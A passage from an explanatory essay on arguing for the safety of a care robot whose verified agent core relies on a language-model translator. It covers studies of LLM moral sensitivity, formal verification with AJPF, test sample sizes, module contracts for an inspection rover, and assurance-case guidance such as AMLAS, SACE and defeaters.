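`(9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835`

which is well within the range the team reported. They also pooled three answers to each story before comparing. A feature that a model mentions 70 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of three independent answers, but a robot that queries its translator once will miss it 30 per cent of the time. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stable answers are necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, because a model that gave the same generic list for every story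 would score perfectly.

How a model is asked about a dilemma also makes a large difference to how many relevant considerations it identifies. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. The recorded reasoning of models from 2025 met 52.7 per cent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations. In a dilemma about using AI in mental health care, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not mention the patients. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar replied that an open answer is not supposed to include every consideration. They asked models to write lists of criteria, as the experts had, and measured how much of the experts' lists the models covered.

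| Model | Open answer | Written list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Even the smallest model in this table covered four fifths of the experts' points when it had to write a list. A longer list is more likely to include a match, so some of the gain may come from listing more points. The best model still missed 11 per cent of the experts' points, and Zhu and Lazar warn that a model may do well on this task but fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

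These studies also don't establish whether a model would detect Anna's confusion. A written story that mentions slurred speech already describes the sound in words, but the robot's translator has to detect the slurring in audio, distinguish it from Anna's usual speech, and connect it with the fall.

### Is noticing part of moral competence?

Kilov and colleagues reject the kind of division in which the translator supplies facts and the symbolic core does the moral reasoning. They hold that moral skill requires being able to tell which features of a situation matter. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street immediately sees that the injury is important and ignores the day of the week. If they noticed only the day, sound principles about helping the injured would be no use to them.

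Even a better rule, such as "respect a refusal unless the person is unable to decide", applies only if the agent recognises the inability. A more general rule, "take every relevant fact into account", assumes that the agent can recognise which facts are relevant, which is the ability in question. If this argument is right, proofs about the symbolic core, or about GRACE's moral module, cover only part of a system's moral competence. The rest depends on whatever supplies the facts and on the people who chose the vocabulary.

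A defender of fixed vocabularies can reply that many machines do not need general moral competence. Snoswell and colleagues themselves allow an exception for agents confined so carefully that people can anticipate all the ethical considerations and resolve the conflicts beforehand. A robot arm that sorts waste on a tray may well qualify, because its designers can list what could go wrong, such as a person reaching into the tray.

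The results of Kwon and colleagues partly support this reply. The fixed questions from moral psychology did at least as well as the features GPT-4 chose. One question, how much the child needed to jump into the pool, was broad enough to cover a child fleeing from a bee, which no designer would have listed separately. But each group of stories varied a single rule, and they argue that no static catalogue of scenarios and judgements could capture morality as a whole, because circumstances keep changing.

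A care home is a harder case than a sorting tray, because residents can say anything and have complicated lives. The home can at least test whether its vocabulary is adequate. If carers review 300 past incidents and find none that depended on a fact outside the vocabulary, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 incidents of the same kind will. This assumes that the carers would have recognised such a fact and that future incidents resemble past ones. If the vocabulary has no term for head injuries, a single incident that depended on one would show that it is incomplete.

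### What the designers can do

With three-valued beliefs, the robot can believe that Anna refuses, believe that she does not, or have no belief either way. The revised plans shown earlier make this distinction for falls, but under them the robot still calls if it merely lacks the belief that Anna refuses. To fix this, the translator would have to report `not_refusing(anna)` explicitly, and the robot would call only if it held that belief. If it has neither belief, it should alert a carer, in case the resident is unconscious.

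This protects Anna when the translator reports that it could not understand her, but not when it confidently reports that she is not refusing. It also has no effect when a predicate is missing, because a predicate that does not exist cannot take a third value.

How a system fills in an unknown value is a moral decision. When GPT-4 could not find the value of a feature in a story, Kwon and colleagues used the feature's average from the other stories. That is reasonable for predicting opinions across many stories. But a care robot that did not hear a refusal and used an average value instead would have no basis for deciding whether to call.

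The revised output grammar already requires the model to report on falls and refusals each time. The designers can extend this requirement to every other predicate by making the model answer a yes-or-no question about each, which should reduce missing reports. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that explicit prompting draws out considerations a model would otherwise omit, though they tested lists of criteria rather than yes-or-no questions.

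Each question is also another chance of a false alarm, so the designers have to limit the list to facts that should change what the robot does.

They could use a language model to suggest additions to the list before deployment. Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that only the models listed and 2,542 that only the experts listed, across the 100 dilemmas where the experts were most likely to have points of their own. Many of the extra items concerned how to present an argument, which a robot does not need. Carers would have to select the useful ones and define them.

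If they add `confused(P)`, the robot needs a new plan at the top of its list:

```
+!attend(P) : fallen(P) & refuses_help(P) & confused(P)  <- alert_carer(P).
```

But with the new predicate, the agent can wrong Anna in a new way. If the translator mistakes an accent or a stammer for confusion, the agent no longer treats her clear refusal as final. Because the predicate is so doubtful, alerting a carer is safer than calling an ambulance, as the carer can find out whether Anna means what she says.

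**A report of unlisted concerns.** The percept `unlisted(anna)` gives the agent no details to reason about, but a model checker can verify that the concern reaches a person:

`□(B refuses_help(anna) ∧ B unlisted(anna) → ◇A alert_carer(anna))`

The revised plans that introduced this predicate lack this property. Their first plan applies whenever Anna has fallen and refuses help, so the robot asks again and ignores the concern. AJPF would return a run in which the robot does this in every round. Replacing `confused(P)` with `unlisted(P)` in the plan above would fix this, provided the percepts stay fixed until the robot acts. Formal checking is useful here because someone has already given the unknown concern a symbol.

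The translator still has to notice that something is wrong. In the experiment by Kilov and colleagues, distractions changed how many features the models listed. If a noisy television affects the translator in the same way, it could determine whether the translator lists an item outside the fixed vocabulary, and so whether the carer receives an alert.

The robot can refer a case to a person when the model requests help or whenever certain percepts occur. There is little evidence on whether models request help when they need it. In the experiment by Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than ordinary people at naming further information that would help, but worse at identifying the relevant features.

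A fixed rule does not depend on that ability. The home could require the robot to alert a carer whenever a resident has fallen and refuses help, without waiting for a second refusal. This rule would bring someone to Anna after her head injury even if neither the designers nor the translator had thought of confusion. It is practical because falls are rare and fairly easy to define, so the robot can refer every such case to a carer. Referring every remark that might matter morally would be impractical, and a morally relevant fact would still go unnoticed when no one has fallen.

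The carer also needs more than the robot's beliefs. If her screen shows only that Anna has fallen and refuses help, she has the same two predicates as the robot and may decide to leave Anna alone. The alert should include the recording or, preferably, bring the carer to the room, where she can hear how Anna is speaking.

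## How can proofs and test results support one safety argument?

The care home has a proof about the robot's plans and can collect test results for its translator, but an inspector would ask whether the robot is safe enough to use in this home. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many industries call it a safety case, and the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

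### Claims, argument steps and evidence

An assurance case divides one main claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. It also needs argument steps that explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a framework for advanced AI that leaves out this explanation. The framework places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, so a reader can't tell why that evidence should rule out such attacks.

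A proof can be one of the pieces of evidence. The assurance case for an underwater vehicle in *ACCESS* (2024), for example, includes formal verification of the vehicle's safety controller. For the care robot, take the requirement that it never calls for help against a refusal. Nobody can show "never" for a language model, so the main claim has to state a rate:

```
Main claim:  When a fallen resident refuses help, the robot calls
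             anyway in at most 1 case in 100 (this home, by day).

  Core:       While the robot believes refuses_help(P),
              it does not call help for P.
              Evidence: model checking with AJPF.

  Translator: It misses at most 1 refusal in 100 in the tests.
              Evidence: labelled recordings.

  Interface:  The tests measure the refusals that the proof
              and the main claim are about, in the conditions of use.
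              Evidence: definitions, labelling instructions,
              records from the home.
```

The argument step runs as follows. The core claim implies that the robot calls against a refusal only if it lacks the belief `refuses_help(P)`. According to the interface claim, it lacks that belief only when the translator has missed a refusal of the kind the tests counted. The translator claim limits how often this happens. If R means that a fallen resident is refusing help, then

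`P(call | R) ≤ P(missed refusal | R) ≤ 0.01`

The first sign is "at most" because a missed refusal does no harm when the translator misses the fall too. The proof is useful because it reduces a question about the whole robot to one error rate that the home can measure.

### The interface branch

The predicate `refuses_help(anna)` appears in the proof and in the test files, but it may not stand for the same thing in both.

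| What has to match | In the proof or main claim | In the tests | A possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Refusing an emergency call | Recordings labelled "refuses help" | Most of the speakers only decline help with a cardigan |
| Time | The belief is present when the robot acts | The report comes at any point in a 20-second recording | A correct report arrives after the call |
| Unit | One fall | One recording | The robot looks several times during a fall |
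| Conditions | Residents on the floor of this home | Actors in a quiet room | A television drowns out the refusal |

The cardigan recordings would be easy to translate, so 300 successes on them would show little about how the translator handles "don't you dare ring anyone".

This branch is the easiest to omit because nobody produces it in their ordinary work. The engineer who runs AJPF produces a proof, and the test team produces an error rate. The two results seem to fit together because they use the same predicate name. If the predicate means something different in each, both results can still be correct, so no tool reports the mismatch. Zheng and colleagues point out that predicates wrongly derived from perception can satisfy an interface's syntax and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. To find such an error, someone has to compare the labelling instructions with the formula,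 preferably with a carer who knows how residents refuse. The carer may also notice a missing predicate.

### A contract for each module of an inspection robot

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, wrote contracts for the modules of a simulated rover in a nuclear waste store. The rover visits 12 waypoints, measures the radiation at each one and returns to the entrance if the level is dangerous. Each contract pairs an assumption about a module's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The team wrote the contracts in first-order logic, which can express statements about every waypoint or every pair of coordinates. They then combined the contracts using versions of the assume-guarantee rule.

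| Module | Guarantee | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Outputs a single estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | Reports arrival when the rover is where it was told to go | 47 simulated runs |
| Agent | Inspects each waypoint and moves on, or leaves if radiation is dangerous | Model checking with AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | Classes readings below 120 as green, below 250 as orange, and the rest as red | Proof by hand |

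The hand proof takes the sensor's input to be the actual radiation at the waypoint, so it does not cover a faulty instrument.

The agent is a Gwendolen program. AJPF's property language deals with beliefs and actions instead of coordinates, so the team translated the agent's contract by hand:

| In the contract | In the property that AJPF checks |
|---|---|
| The rover is at waypoint i | `B going(i) ∧ B movebase_result(_,3)` |
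| Waypoint i has been inspected | `B inspected(i)` |
| Radiation is neither red nor orange | `¬B danger_red ∧ ¬B danger_orange` |
| There is no waypoint i + 1 | `B going(12) ∧ B movebase_result(_,3)` |
| The command is to inspect waypoint i | `D inspect` |

The code 3 reports a successful movement, and D refers to the agent's last action. A guarantee of the form `H ⇒ C` became `□(H′ → ◇C′)`, where H′ and C′ are the translated parts. For waypoint 4, one of the resulting properties is

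`□(B going(4) ∧ B movebase_result(_,3) ∧ ¬B danger_red ∧ ¬B danger_orange ∧ ¬B going(0) → ◇B going(5))`

The team checked that if the agent believes it has reached waypoint 4, has no belief about danger and is not already leaving, it eventually heads for waypoint 5. The team checked a similar property for each waypoint, and also that the agent eventually heads towards the entrance if it believes there is dangerous radiation.

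The translation dropped the coordinates because AJPF's property language does not handle decimal numbers well. It also turned a statement about every waypoint into a separate property for each one, as with the nine squares of the search-and-rescue grid, so the result covers only this route. Because the action `inspect` does not name a waypoint, an agent could have skipped waypoint 4 and still satisfied the property by inspecting waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and also checked that the agent comes to believe it has made the inspection, although the printed formula leaves out the waypoint's number.

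Translating "safe radiation" from the contract into the AJPF property also changes its meaning. In the contract, the status always has one of three values, so "neither red nor orange" means green. The AJPF property uses negation as failure, so there it means only that the agent doesn't hold either belief. If no reading ever arrives, the agent continues to the next waypoint, much as the care robot keeps watch when its translator delivers nothing.

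The translation also repaired a slip in the contract. As printed, the guarantee about leaving requires, for every number i, that the command be to move to the entrance if radiation is dangerous or there is no waypoint i + 1. Nothing connects i to the rover's position, and there is no waypoint 51, so the case i = 50 would always require the rover to leave, even before it had inspected anything. The team checked a sensible version in AJPF, but the system-level property it derived refers to the guarantees as written. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the link between contracts and verification is not formal, which let the team check what it meant but also left the difference between the two versions unrecorded.

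In the navigation tests, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from its goal, with a best result of 8 and a worst of 43. The team concluded that the module meets its contract because the average was within the 25-centimetre tolerance they had set, but at least one run was outside it. (The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres must be wrong, because the best and worst results alone would make it at least 3.7 centimetres. The team probably meant 4 centimetres.) A radiation reading taken 43 centimetres from a waypoint may still be useful, but someone has to decide that and write it down, because the proof about the agent counts every reported arrival as a success.

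The team's tool, VANDA, also generates monitors that check the guarantees while the rover runs. In an experiment, the monitors added negligible time on average over 30 runs. VANDA does not monitor assumptions, so an assumption about the surroundings, such as that the radiation sensor is accurate, would need a separate monitor.

### How much can a test show?

Suppose the translator misses a refusal with probability p, and the recordings are independent. The probability that it makes no mistake in n recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim with 95 per cent confidence, the home needs enough recordings that a translator with an error rate of p or worse would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

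`(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05`, which gives `n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p`

For p = 1 per cent, this is 299 recordings, so 300 without a failure support an error rate below about 1 per cent. A rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Any failure raises the number:

| Failures in the test | Recordings needed for a rate below 1 in 100 | For a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,000 |
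| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |

By the same calculation, the failure rate could be as high as nearly 10 per cent if one of 47 navigation runs fell outside the tolerance.

A care home can't easily collect enough real refusals. If it has two falls a week and one fallen resident in five refuses help, it records about 21 refusals a year, so collecting 300 would take more than 14 years. It will have to use actors or refusals from other situations. That quickly supplies the 300 recordings needed for the translator branch, but the interface branch then needs evidence that these recordings resemble real refusals after a fall.

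The recordings also have to be independent. If ten actors each read the same 30 sentences, the 300 recordings amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials, because the translator tends to make the same errors each time a sentence is repeated.

Tuning the prompt on the test recordings can make a translator look more reliable than it is. A translator that misses exactly 1 per cent of refusals has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 refusals with no misses. If an engineer tries 20 prompts, each with that error rate and with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. She would then adopt a prompt that passed by chance and report no failures. To avoid this, she can use one set of recordings to choose the prompt and a fresh set, used once, to support the claim.

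### When the evidence lapses

A test result applies only to the tested combination of model, prompt, settings, microphone and people speaking. A new model's score on a general benchmark can't replace the home's own tests, because the home's claim is about one kind of mistake. Even a small change to the prompt can matter. For example, an instruction to "ignore casual remarks" might make the model discard "oh, I'm all right down here".

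| Change | Core | Translator | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Proof stands | Repeat the tests | Check that it treats unclear answers as before |
| New prompt | Proof stands | Repeat the tests | Compare its definitions with the labelling instructions |
| New resident | Add her percepts and repeat the proof | Add recordings of her or people who speak like her | Check that the test conditions include hers |
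| New plan | Repeat the proof | Tests stand | Check that the plan uses each predicate in the tested sense |

The core claim stands in the first two rows only if the new outputs stay within the verified vocabulary.

An average miss rate can hide how badly the translator works for a new resident. Suppose it misses 0.5 per cent of refusals by 39 residents, and a 40th moves in who has had a stroke that affects her speech. If it misses 30 per cent of her refusals, the robot may ignore them, but the average rises only to about 1.2 per cent, assuming everyone refuses equally often.

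Contracts can limit the work needed when a module changes. Luckcuck and colleagues replaced the rover's Gwendolen agent with an algorithm that they verified in Dafny against the same contract, so the other modules needed no new verification. Zheng and colleagues hope for the same with learned components. However, only another round of tests can show whether a replacement language model meets its contract, whereas Dafny could prove this for the algorithm.

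### What existing guidance offers

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for arguing that a learned component is safe within a larger system. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage supplies a reusable argument pattern, which a team fills in with its own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, reports that the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

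The requirements stage deals directly with part of the interface. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The guidance turns this into a requirement that a network can meet, which is that the box drawn around a pedestrian may exceed the smallest possible box by no more than 10 per cent in any dimension. For the care robot, the corresponding step is to turn "don't call against her wishes" into a requirement on the rate of missed refusals, and to define what counts as a missed refusal.

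AMLAS covers only the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that the requirements given to the component are correct, and leave that assumption to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. A supplier could therefore complete an AMLAS case for the translator, but the home would still have to show that a missed-refusal rate was the right thing to limit.

The guidance dates from February 2021 and focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, particularly classifiers. A language model restricted to four answers is close to a classifier, so the stages on requirements and verification suit it fairly well. The stages on data and learning are harder to complete when the home buys a commercial model whose training data it can't inspect. None of the six stages is devoted to prompts or to models that the supplier replaces remotely.

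SACE, a companion method with eight stages, covers the whole system and its surroundings. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* places it above AMLAS, so the interface branch would naturally belong in SACE. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as meant for complex but known environments. A care home's rooms and routines are known, but nobody can list in advance what its residents might say. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has also published the BIG argument, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents as a whole-system approach with technical and social parts.

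### An agenda from October 2026

Zheng and colleagues address large learned models more directly, in a research agenda that reports no experiments. They recommend leaving the language model outside the trusted part of the system and making the symbols it produces an "assurance boundary", where engineers can apply testing, proof and monitoring separately.

Besides naming a predicate, the interface should specify where a report came from, how long it remains valid, how certain it is and what happens when the model can't determine whether the predicate is true. The care robot would then receive `refuses_help(anna)` together with the time, a confidence estimate and a link to Anna's words. Zheng and colleagues would also put the conditions of use into a contract, but they stress that the contract documents expectations and doesn't guarantee that they will be met.

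During operation, the system would use the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from a capable but unverified controller to a simple, verified one. For the care robot, the simple controller might only alert a carer. Proofs would determine which conditions the monitor checks, and tests would set its numerical thresholds, such as how uncertain a report may be before the robot stops relying on it. These thresholds would still be empirical estimates. The design works best for failures that the monitor can detect, and it can't detect when the language model misses a person's refusal but reports high confidence.

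The agenda identifies four unsolved problems:

- Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures and people's expectations, and a formula derived from them may omit an exception.
- A symbolic description may leave out or distort something in the physical world. If a pedestrian is missing from it, correct reasoning can still lead to a collision.
- Nobody has a satisfactory account of how proofs, test results, simulations and field observations combine into one claim about a system.
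- An assurance case has to remain valid, and convincing to regulators, while models and surroundings change.

Zheng and colleagues reject merging all the evidence into a single confidence score, because a proof and a failure rate depend on different assumptions. They suggest starting with tasks where an independent tool can check a model's output. They leave direct verification of unrestricted general-purpose models for last, and argue that a system can be used safely before then.

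### Does a proof make the case look stronger than it is?

An inspector who reads that AJPF examined every execution may trust the whole robot more than the evidence justifies. Suppose she is certain of the core claim, fairly sure of the translator claim and 70 per cent sure of the interface claim. She can't be more than 70 per cent sure that all three are true, and a more thorough proof of the core would not change that. The people writing the safety argument may also prefer to extend the proof, because they know how to do it and it produces impressive numbers.

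*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and a failure to represent uncertainty among the published criticisms of assurance cases. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases for advanced AI have bad effects on people's reasoning, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

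One remedy is to record doubts in the case itself. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, include general templates for defeaters, which authors can use to strengthen and review an argument. The care home's list might begin like this:

| Doubt | Branch | Response | State |
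|---|---|---|---|
| The formula ignores a refusal once the robot drops the belief | Core | Store refusals until the resident accepts help, and repeat the proof | Resolved |
| The supplier may change the model without notice | Translator | Fix the version by contract and retest a sample every night | Reduced |
| Actors refuse more clearly than residents do | Interface | Compare staged recordings with real incidents | Open |
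| A refusal may come from confusion, for which there is no predicate | Interface | Alert a carer to every refusal after a fall | Reduced |

This layout makes the open doubt about the actors as visible as the completed proof. The responses also include changes to the robot, which may help more than further tests would. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash when tested.

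Defeaters don't fully answer the objection, because the list contains only doubts that somebody has thought of, and people who write a safety case are badly placed to find its weaknesses. The home should ask people outside the project to add to the list, including night staff and residents' families. An open doubt also needs a consequence, or recording it becomes another form of paper safety. For example, until the home has compared the actors with real residents, it could use the robot only when a carer is close enough to cancel a call, and write that restriction into the main claim.
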